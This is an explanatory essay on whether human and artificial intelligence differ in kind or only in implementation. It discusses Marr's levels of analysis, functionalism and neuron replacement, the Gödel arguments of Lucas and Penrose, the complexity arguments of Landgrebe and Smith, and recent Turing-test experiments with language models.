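# Is Human Intelligence Different in Kind from Artificial Intelligence, or Only in Implementation?

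## What it means to differ in kind, in degree or in implementation

The question of whether human and artificial intelligence are the same sort of thing belongs to the philosophy of mind and is older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that human beings are nothing but machines. René Descartes, as an essay in Aeon recounts, thought that animal bodies were elaborate clockwork but that people must also have a separable mind. Today the question mostly concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. On the kind view, human and machine intelligence differ fundamentally, while on the implementation view they are the same capacity, implemented in neurons or in computer chips.

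Both views have recent defenders. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence, meaning competence across most cognitive tasks. Chen concluded, as Erika Johnson reported for the university, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Enzo Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that the distinction between human and artificial participants in a conversation is "not one of degree but of kind".

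These two positions contradict each other less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues discuss what the systems can do, while Fenoglio asks whether a system can make a commitment and answer for it, and he holds that more capability would not change his verdict. Much of the wider debate is also between people addressing different questions, so the terms need to be defined before the arguments can be compared.

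### Intelligence, consciousness and personhood

Intelligence here means the capacity to solve problems and reach goals across varied and new situations. Machine-learning researchers use a similar definition, which the Aeon essay gives as the capacity to solve problems. Programmers of the 1950s and 1960s thought of intelligence more narrowly, as a store of explicit facts plus the ability to deduce solutions from them. Intelligence as defined here can vary in amount, so two systems differ in degree when one has more of it than the other. They differ in kind when no change in amount would remove the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes a matching distinction between asking whether machines can think at all and asking whether they can reach the human level. Only someone who answers yes to the first question has a reason to measure how far machines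 have got.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain or the look of a colour, is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thought and feeling can exist without each other. The encyclopedia's examples include angels, whom Christian orthodoxy perhaps supposed to think without sensation, and Aristotle's lower animals, which feel without thinking. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth grants that present systems are arguably already intelligent but doubts that they are conscious. A claim about machine intelligence therefore does not depend on a theory of experience, and evidence that a machine feels nothing would not show that it cannot solve problems.

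A person, in the sense that matters to law and ethics, is someone who can hold rights and duties. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes one philosophical tradition that bases personhood on consciousness and another that bases it on rationality, but endorses neither. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral status requires experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two of the philosophers surveyed in *Artificial Persons* (2026), argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together imply that some AI systems could have well-being without experience. Ladak, also surveyed there, thinks sufficiently complex preferences and goals might be enough for moral status. If experience is required, a machine could outdo every human mathematician and still have no moral status.

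### Four claims inside "different in kind"

Someone who calls human intelligence different in kind may mean any of these:

- People have a property that machines lack.
- People and machines work by different mechanisms.
- Machines could never close the gap, whatever engineers do.
- The two call for different moral or legal treatment.

None of the four entails another, as ordinary human cases show. If one twin speaks Finnish and the other doesn't, the first has an ability her sister lacks, but their brains work alike, the sister could learn, and they have the same legal rights. When two clerks add up a bill, one on paper and one on her fingers, only their mechanisms differ. A runner may train all her life without closing the gap with a faster rival, but the gap is only in speed. A girl gains the legal right to vote on her eighteenth birthday, though nothing about how her mind works changes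 overnight.

The same independence appears in the published arguments. Fenoglio bases the difference on a social property. When people speak, they undertake commitments, others hold them to account, and they bear the consequences. Greater capability does not supply this standing, so the difference is one of kind by the strict definition above. Yet he leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire the standing within some future set of institutions. A difference in kind therefore need not be permanent, and a change in the system's social position would remove this one.

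Other writers move more quickly from what current machines lack to what no machine could have. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, published in American Scientist in 2019, before today's language models, ranks machines with thermostats and autopilots at the bottom and says that no machine built so far has any intelligence. Its title also suggests that intelligence may lie beyond computation altogether. That is a claim about every possible computer, so it needs its own argument beyond the claim that existing machines lack a property.

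Humans and machines could also share a property, such as thought, without sharing the mechanism that produces it. "Strong AI" is the thesis that some artificial computation is thought, and "computationalism" is the thesis that all thought is computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these are logically independent. One could consistently believe that human thought is not computation and that some machines think anyway.

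### Marr's three levels

Experiments can test the claim about mechanisms more directly than the others, but it is vague until someone specifies the level at which the mechanisms differ. The standard way to specify the level comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels.

Marr illustrated his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what problem the device solves and why it solves that one. The register adds because the rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents the numbers and what steps it takes to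 get from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

An electronic circuit, a person using a Japanese abacus and a person using pencil and paper can all add 36 and 59 to get 95, but they follow different procedures. The person with pencil and paper works in decimal digits from right to left. She adds 6 and 9 to make 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to make 9. On the abacus, where each rod stands for a decimal place, the operator usually works from left to right. She sets 36 and adds 5 to the tens rod, which now shows 8. The units rod has no room for 9 more, so she adds one to the tens and takes one from the units, which leaves 9 and 5. A typical circuit holds the numbers in binary, as 100100 and 111011. It adds them column by column from the right, with a single carry out of the column that stands for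 32, to get 1011111, or 95.

The schoolchild adds with a brain and a pencil, the abacus operator with a brain and beads on rods, and the circuit with transistors. Similar materials do not always go with similar procedures. The circuit and the child both start with the smallest column and carry leftwards, but the abacus operator does not, although her brain is like the child's. Marr noted that pocket calculators mostly worked in decimal. A calculator of that type could follow the same steps as the child. Marr also described a computer that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to run a standard unbeatable method for noughts and crosses.

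The phrase "only in implementation" is therefore ambiguous. In a narrow sense, it means that people and machines follow the same procedure in different physical materials, like the child and the decimal calculator. In a broad sense, it means that they solve the same problem, even if their procedures differ, like the child and the abacus operator. A single well-documented difference in procedure would refute the narrow claim for the task in question. Researchers have traced how one language model adds these same numbers, and it does not use the schoolbook method. The broad claim is compatible with such findings. It is also compatible with one version of the kind view, because someone who uses "different in kind" to mean "different procedure" can still accept that people and machines solve the same problem.

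Even Marr's implementation level may be too coarse. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides it into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions it serves in a living organism, and its coupling to an environment. Someone who calls the difference "merely physical" could be dismissing any of these, and the last two include much of what those who defend a difference in kind care about.

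The top level, the problem a system solves, is also hard to specify. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to both minds and models. They derive the problem people solve from the pressures of their environment, and the problem a language model solves from its training objective, which is chiefly to predict the next piece of text. A model that answers "95" may therefore be solving a different problem from the child's, namely what text is likely to come next. They cite a result on GPT-4, now an old model, which counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that appears less often in text. Counting 29 letters should be about as hard as counting 30. Newer models may not fail in the same way, but the result shows that the choice of top-level description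 has measurable consequences.

Marr gave little weight to the common objection that the brain works in parallel and computers work serially. He replied that this is a difference of algorithm, and that a programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one. His reply counters the claim that computers could never do what brains do, but it doesn't settle whether existing computers do it in the same way.

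### How a brain and a language model come by their abilities

A brain begins with inherited wiring rules. The human genome holds about a billion bits of information, while a full list of the connections in the cortex would need at least a million billion, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The genome must therefore specify rules for connecting neurons rather than list most of the connections. To test whether compact rules can produce ability, they had a small artificial network of about 2,000 numbers generate the 600,000 connection strengths of a larger one. Before any training of its own, the larger network recognised 94% of unfamiliar handwritten digits, against about 98% for a fully trained one. In a child, learning builds on this inheritance. The young brain grows more neurons and connections than it needs and eliminates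 many that fail to join working circuits, and particular experiences have an outsized effect during certain sensitive periods. For example, people who learn a second language later rarely reach native-like command of its sounds and grammar, as Taliaz (2026) notes in *Early life shifts in cortical inhibitory–excitatory balance underlies sensitive periods*. Forming connections takes roughly five to ten years in humans but only months in macaques, according to the review *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*.

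A language model begins as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that is typically random at first. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in several lifetimes. This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and reward it for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for results that a computer can check. Many recent models also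 learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The finished weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy exactly. Nobody writes the model's procedures into that file, so although engineers understand the hardware very well, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes, what the weights compute is still largely a research problem.

### Two senses of weaponisation

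The comparison matters particularly for worries about weaponising intelligence, which can mean two things. The first is using expertise to make or aim weapons. People have always done this with human experts, and criminals now do it with AI. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes their use of general-purpose systems to write harmful code and find weaknesses in software. The usual measure of this risk is uplift, or how much more harm a person can do with a tool than without it. The second meaning is handing the use of force to the system itself, as with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. The natural human comparison is a chemist for a model that gives advice on explosives and a soldier for an autonomous weapon, so an argument that people and machines pose the same danger could hold in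 one case and fail in the other.

### The positions

Proponents of the kind view make their strongest case when they name a specific property, show that intelligence requires it, and explain why more computing power or training would not produce it. Fenoglio proposes participation in practices where people hold one another to account. Others propose understanding, a living body or a soul. These arguments are usually most vulnerable at the second step, because an opponent can accept that people have the property but deny that it has anything to do with solving problems.

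Defenders of the implementation view make roughly that reply. Chen and colleagues distinguish what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have evolved, and they treat the human brain as one cognitive architecture among others. The view is easiest to defend in its broad sense, as the claim that humans and machines solve the same problems. Its defenders need to explain how general the match must be and why a match in performance is enough.

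Some people reject the choice. They hold that humans and machines have different profiles of ability, not different amounts of a single quantity. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system excels on difficult tests and fails at some basic tasks. A machine's profile can differ greatly from the human one without including any new kind of ability, and a machine can gain on people in one respect while it makes no progress in another. The drawback of this view is that it gives no overall verdict, so people who want to know whether a machine is "as intelligent as" a person have to specify which abilities they mean.

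The remaining position is that the question is badly posed. Alan Turing thought "Can machines think?" was too ill-defined to discuss, and in 1950 he replaced it with a game in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. In *Turing cycles* (2026), the philosopher P. D. Magnus disputes some details of the argument by Chen and colleagues but finds a bigger problem in the question they set out to answer. On this view, once someone has specified the property, level and treatment they mean, there is no further fact about whether the two intelligences are "really" the same. Narrower questions, such as whether a machine could ever close a particular gap, still have answers and are worth asking.

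## The argument that only functional organisation matters

The main philosophical case for the implementation view rests on functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever its material. On this theory, to believe that it is raining is to be in a state that the sight of rain tends to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, tends to make one pick up an umbrella. Functionalists care about more than outward behaviour, because a state's role includes its relations to other inner states. Applied to intelligence, the theory yields this argument:

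1. Intelligence consists in functional organisation, which is the way a system's inputs and inner states together determine its outputs and its next inner states.
2. Different materials can have the same functional organisation.
3. A computer can have the functional organisation of a human brain.
4. A computer could therefore have the same intelligence as a person.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Premise 2 matters because, if it were false, no silicon device could satisfy premise 3.

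### Where the premises come from

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied the first two premises in papers from the 1960s. He argued against the view that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. He pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ, so defenders of that view would have to find one physical state common to all of them. He thought it more likely that the animals share a functional organisation. Philosophers call the idea that one mental state can occur in physically different systems "multiple realisability".

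Jerry Fodor extended the idea in 1974 from psychology to other sciences. Economists have laws about payments, but a payment can be a handful of coins, a string of shells or a signature on a cheque, so no single physical description fits all payments. Both sides of the debate use the idea. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, builds on Fodor to argue that no single advance in computer architecture can produce general intelligence, because some of its requirements are developmental, legal or economic and do not reduce to computational ones.

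Putnam at first pictured functional organisation as a machine table, a list of what a device does in each of its states. Ned Block, another American philosopher, gave the example of a drinks machine that charges ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins. In its starting state, a ten-cent coin produces a drink, while a five-cent coin produces nothing and moves the machine into a waiting state. In the waiting state, a five-cent coin produces a drink, a ten-cent coin produces a drink and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to the start. Being in the waiting state just means needing five cents more for a drink. These rules are the machine's entire organisation, and cogs, a chip or a clerk with a rulebook could carry them out.

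Premise 3 goes back to Alan Turing. In 1936 he described imaginary devices that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table, and he proved that one of them, the universal machine, can carry out the computations of any other. The universal machine reads the other machine's table from its own tape as data and carries out the instructions. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, stresses that the universal machine follows the other machine's procedure as well as reaching the same answers. An ordinary computer with enough memory is universal in this sense.

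Turing's proof covers only what a machine table can describe. He acknowledged in 1950 that the nervous system varies continuously, whereas a digital computer moves between separate states, but he thought the difference would not show in the computer's answers. For example, a continuous calculating device might give slightly different values for pi on different occasions, and a digital computer could imitate it by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Premise 3 therefore needs an assumption that Turing did not prove, that a computer can calculate accurately enough whatever the brain does that matters for intelligence.

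### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment gives the argument much of its intuitive force. Zenon Pylyshyn published a version in 1980, and Hans Moravec and David Chalmers later developed others. A surgeon replaces one of a woman's roughly 86 billion neurons with a device that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals at the same moments. The neighbouring neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so they fire as before. So do the nerves to her hands and mouth, and her behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one until none are left.

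Suppose she lost her intelligence somewhere along the way. If she lost it all at once, a single neuron out of 86 billion separated an intelligent person from an unintelligent device, although both would have filled in the same crossword. If she lost it gradually, at some point she had half her former intelligence but could still solve every problem she could solve before. Neither makes sense if intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals, so it seems she never lost it.

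This is persuasive because each device goes on doing for the rest of the woman's brain what the neuron did, not because the steps are small. Small steps can add up to a large change, as when a man loses his hairs one at a time and ends up bald, although no single hair makes the difference. If the surgeon could swap all the neurons in one operation, the result would be the same.

The argument is easier to defend for intelligence than for consciousness. John Searle thought that a patient's experience might shrink away during such an operation while her behaviour continued, and Chalmers wrote his version to argue against that possibility. Problem-solving could not so easily disappear while behaviour stayed the same. Someone can still reject premise 1 and say that intelligence requires more than problem-solving, such as life, or the understanding that Searle's Chinese Room is meant to show a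 program lacks. But that objection does not depend on the surgery, since it would apply equally to a machine built from scratch.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what "the same signals" includes. Neurons respond to hormones and to chemicals that drift between cells, and they strengthen, weaken, grow and lose connections. A device that copied only the electrical pulses might let the woman continue her conversation for a while, but she would soon have trouble forming lasting memories, which depend on changes in connections, so the device would have to copy those changes too. It probably would not have to copy every molecule, since a pulse that reaches a synapse often releases no transmitter and the brain evidently tolerates this unreliability. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly and let many deaf people follow speech,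 show that neurons can work with signals from a device, but they replace part of the ear rather than any brain tissue involved in thinking.

The thought experiment also assumes that the devices could exist, and it does not require them to be computers. If neurons did something useful that no computation could reproduce, a program could not replace them, but a device made of some exotic material might. The experiment therefore supports premises 1 and 2 but leaves premise 3 open.

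### How finely the organisation must match

Premise 2 is hard to assess until someone specifies what counts as the same organisation. A second drinks machine could have two copies of the starting state and use them on alternate sales. It would give out the same drinks and change as Block's machine for any sequence of coins. The two machines have the same organisation if we compare their behaviour, but not if we compare their tables.

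Block described the resulting dilemma in 1978. If two systems must match down to individual neurons, no two people have the same organisation, and the standard excludes creatures that plainly have minds. If a very coarse match is enough, such as taking in information and acting usefully on it, a thermostat qualifies. A defender of the implementation view has to choose a standard between these extremes and apply it to people and machines alike. Putnam himself gave up functionalism. In 1988 he argued that systems that run different programs can share a belief, just as systems made of different materials can, which would make even the program too fine a description of what two believers have in common.

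Other critics doubt the biological evidence. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had compared brains in much finer detail than minds. They counted hunger in a person and hunger in an octopus as the same psychological state, but treated any anatomical difference as a different brain state. Neuroscientists instead match brain areas across species despite such differences. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped corresponding areas of the cortex across many species, and much of what researchers know about human vision comes from studying macaques. Such work would fail if each species performed the same function by unrelated means. When minds and brains are compared at the same level of detail, many supposed examples of multiple realisation disappear.

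Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test for multiple realisation in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems must perform the same function in ways that differ in some respect relevant to that function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail the test, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull the cork. A waiter's corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings and a toothed rack pass it. Biological cases are harder to judge. In one set of experiments, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals learned to see with it. The rerouted cortex developed some of the layout typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply, so the machinery was less different than it first appeared and the function was not quite the same. Polger and Shapiro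 conclude that multiple realisation is much rarer than functionalists had supposed.

These criticisms weaken Putnam's evidence more than they weaken premise 2. Like the aluminium corkscrew, a silicon neuron that does exactly what the original did may not be an interesting case of multiple realisation, but the argument needs only a change of material. The criticisms are a bigger problem for the argument that, since people and octopuses share mental states, a cortex and a language model might easily share them too. In terms of Marr's levels, neuron replacement supports the claim that the same procedure could run in another material, but not the claim that a very different procedure would amount to the same intelligence.

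### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The best-known attack on premise 3 comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher John Lucas made it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules of proof that a machine could apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to the claim that F does not prove G. If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, and G is true.

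Lucas and Penrose reasoned roughly as follows:

1. If a mathematician's mind works like a computer, some formal system F captures everything she could come to know in mathematics.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its sentence G.
3. She can nevertheless see that G is true.
4. So F does not capture everything she could know, and the same holds for any other system.

Penrose concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can reproduce. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still includes the Gödel argument in a wider case against computational theories of mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the Gödel argument and says most experts do too. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) adds that developers built today's AI systems without any special machinery for self-reference, and that the systems can still discuss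 themselves and Gödel's theorem.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes too much, and *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) also identifies it as the doubtful premise. The mathematician can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. She may have good reasons to trust a short list of axioms for arithmetic, but the F in this argument would have to match her entire mathematical ability and would probably be enormous and unreadable. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction. In 1967, Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's work that a person might be a machine without being able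 to work out which one.

Lucas answered that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people who notice a contradiction withdraw something. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* suggests that Gödel's theorems may limit language models because probability and statistics are formal systems. However, a model's answers are not theorems of the mathematics that describes how it works, and it can give false answers and contradict itself, as people can. In 1947, Turing made the related point that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

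In 1994 Penrose tried to repair the argument by having the mathematician suppose that she is F and assume that her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers replied that anyone who claims to know that her own reasoning is sound already runs into a contradiction, whether or not she is a machine.

The dispute was mostly hypothetical until machines began to prove important theorems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and described the central construction as "some alien craziness". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced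 a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and is written in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every logical step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Whether they differ is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

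Lucas and Penrose claimed that people can recognise truths outside whatever system a machine embodies. The Lean proofs do not refute this. Each is a derivation inside a formal system, and neither Lucas nor Penrose denied that machines can produce such derivations. Given unlimited time, a crude program could produce them all by listing every possible derivation in order. The proofs also do not show that machines can escape Gödel's limit, because Lean's logic, if it is consistent, has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. People may have reasons to accept that sentence, such as long use of the system without finding a contradiction or an argument in a stronger theory, but a model can give the same reasons.

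The proofs do count against Penrose's broader idea that the insight mathematicians use in their ordinary work is beyond computation. If deep proofs required such insight, programs should have stalled long before the Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson lists another October result that fits this point, a computer program's proof that no algorithm can solve polynomial equations over the rational numbers in general.

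Penrose's defenders can still say that the machines produce proofs without understanding them. When Aaronson wrote in October, people had understood almost none of the new proofs. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a proof in the logical sense from one that mathematicians can understand and use, and they hold that the first does not really solve a problem. But their complaint is about what human readers gain, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that. The machines' failures don't help Penrose much either. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, but these were open problems, so people had failed to solve them too.

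### Complex systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith attack premise 3 without relying on Gödel. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they start from complex systems such as the weather, markets and living things. Such systems have changing parts and shifting boundaries with their environment, energy flows through them, and small initial differences can grow large. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no mathematical model captures such systems well enough, and that a computer can only run mathematical models.

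Simon reconstructs two arguments from the book. He calls a model adequate, roughly, if its errors are too small to matter for the purpose at hand. The coping argument runs:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope with a world full of them.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by adequately modelling some of these systems.
4. So brains are not computers.

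The emulation argument starts from the same first premise but applies it to the brain:

1. No computer can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. Brains are systems of this type.
3. If no computer can adequately model a brain, no computer can emulate one closely enough.
4. If no computer can emulate a brain closely enough, brains are not computers.
5. So brains are not computers.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means managing as well as someone with adequate models would, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a given street at three o'clock a month from now, so travellers pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. "Cope" could also mean muddling through as people actually do, but that relies on rules of thumb, which computers can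 follow. Simon adds that complexity alone explains little about success, since a hurricane is complex and does not last long.

His reply to the emulation argument distinguishes copying one individual from producing another example of the same type. Forecasters cannot predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a typical hurricane. Similarly, a computer might have human-level intelligence even if it could not reproduce every choice that one particular person will make. Artificial networks can also be unpredictable, since nobody can reproduce all of a network's decisions without its exact weights, yet such a network is certainly a computation.

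Simon compares the case to the drum machines of the 1980s. The SP-1200 could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people made real music with it. A sceptic would have to show that this timing is what makes something music. Likewise, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that what a computer fails to reproduce in the brain is what makes people intelligent. The same reply can be used to defend the neuron-replacement argument. Even if tiny differences between the devices and the original neurons eventually led the woman to make different choices, she could still solve problems just as well.

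Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known mathematical methods cannot model the brain, which leaves open whether other methods could. He doubts, too, that anyone needs the precision they demand. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport borrows his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro's observation that human intelligence covers a range. A machine only has to get within that range, and there is no standard brain for it to copy.

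In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) restate their case around a statistical property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They use a gamble to show how the two averages can differ. In each round a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 20 rounds, a player who started with £100 and won ten rounds has about £35, while the average over all possible players is about £265, because a few of them become very rich.

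Developers train an AI model to make few errors on past data. Good results there predict good results later only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of the past can be adequate. Defenders of AI often cite theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith reply that these theorems do not guarantee that training will find the right network, and that they assume a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. Simon had cited the same mathematics as evidence of how much computation can do. Both uses are fair, because the theorems concern what a network could represent, not what it will learn.

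Landgrebe and Smith also answer an argument from physics. According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. They object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. But they describe themselves as strict materialists, and write that they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known and that their view allows for simulation in principle.

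That concession matters for premise 3, which requires only that a computer can have the brain's organisation. If Landgrebe and Smith accept that a suitable program might exist and deny only that anyone could obtain it, they no longer dispute that this is possible in principle. Their remaining claim, that machines will never close the gap in practice, is doubtful because engineers may not need a model of the brain. Evolution produced brains without one, and training produces procedures in language models that nobody wrote down. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic events without preparation, but this is the coping premise again, and Simon's umbrella applies to it. A very short program can also handle their own gamble by working out the typical loss and declining to play, although they warn that real complex systems are not so simple.

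They also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. OpenAI's October proofs, released three days before their paper, contain constructions that no mathematician had written. That is strong evidence against the prediction in its general form. But mathematics has fixed rules, so success there doesn't show how well machines will do in a conversation or a business, where the rules keep changing.

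### Possible machines and present language models

If its premises hold, the functionalist argument shows that some possible computer could match a person, but it does not show which one. A universal machine can run any program, including one that only plays noughts and crosses, and the argument applies only to a program with the brain's organisation. Developers made language models by training networks of a different design on text, not by copying neurons, and nothing in the replacement experiment suggests that these models have the organisation the surgeon preserved.

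Someone who thinks present models are intelligent can respond that the models do not need the brain's organisation, because more than one organisation can produce intelligence. That may be true, but it makes premise 3 irrelevant to their case, and their evidence has to come from what the models can do. Someone who thinks the models share human organisation at some coarser level has to say which level, and then look inside both the models and the brain to check.

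## Whether performance shows that a machine is intelligent

The case for calling present models intelligent rests mostly on what they can do. Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine this way. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he describes a game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

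Turing preferred this question to "Can machines think?" because he said that answering the original by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. The typed messages hide looks and voices, which have nothing to do with thinking, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. About thirty seconds later the answer comes back as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

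Turing thought that success in the imitation game was sufficient to show intelligence, but not necessary. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might think but fail to pass for a human because it thinks differently. Philosophers kept asking the original question, "Can machines think?", although Turing had dismissed it as meaningless. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends them in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), citing James Moor's 1976 point that if the question means nothing, nobody can judge whether the game is a good substitute for it.

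### The test that GPT-4.5 passed

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, but it took about 75 years. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, first ran a simpler version of the test in which each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people.

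Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used the harder version with three parties. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and as human witnesses. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The programs delayed their replies to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy nineteen-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words. They chose it 36% of the time when it was instructed only to convince them that it was human. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without it.

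For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for key words and returns stock replies. If someone types "I know everybody laughed at me", it may ask "Who in particular are you thinking of?". Interrogators still picked ELIZA as the human over a real person in 23% of games, and some explained that an AI would not be so rude.

These results meet Turing's prediction even without the persona, because interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 36% of the time and so were right only 64% of the time. The results are weaker evidence about intelligence. The persona doubled the model's score by changing its style, without giving it any new ability to solve problems. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The score of 73% is also odd for a test of whether people can tell the model from a human, because interrogators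 who saw no difference would have chosen the model half the time. They evidently noticed a difference but took it as a sign that the model was the human.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. They add that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but seeming more human than an undergraduate in a five-minute chat is very different from solving varied and new problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as settled that current models pass. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people still deny that models have passed, while others accept that they have but deny that this shows intelligence.

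### The argument from equal standards

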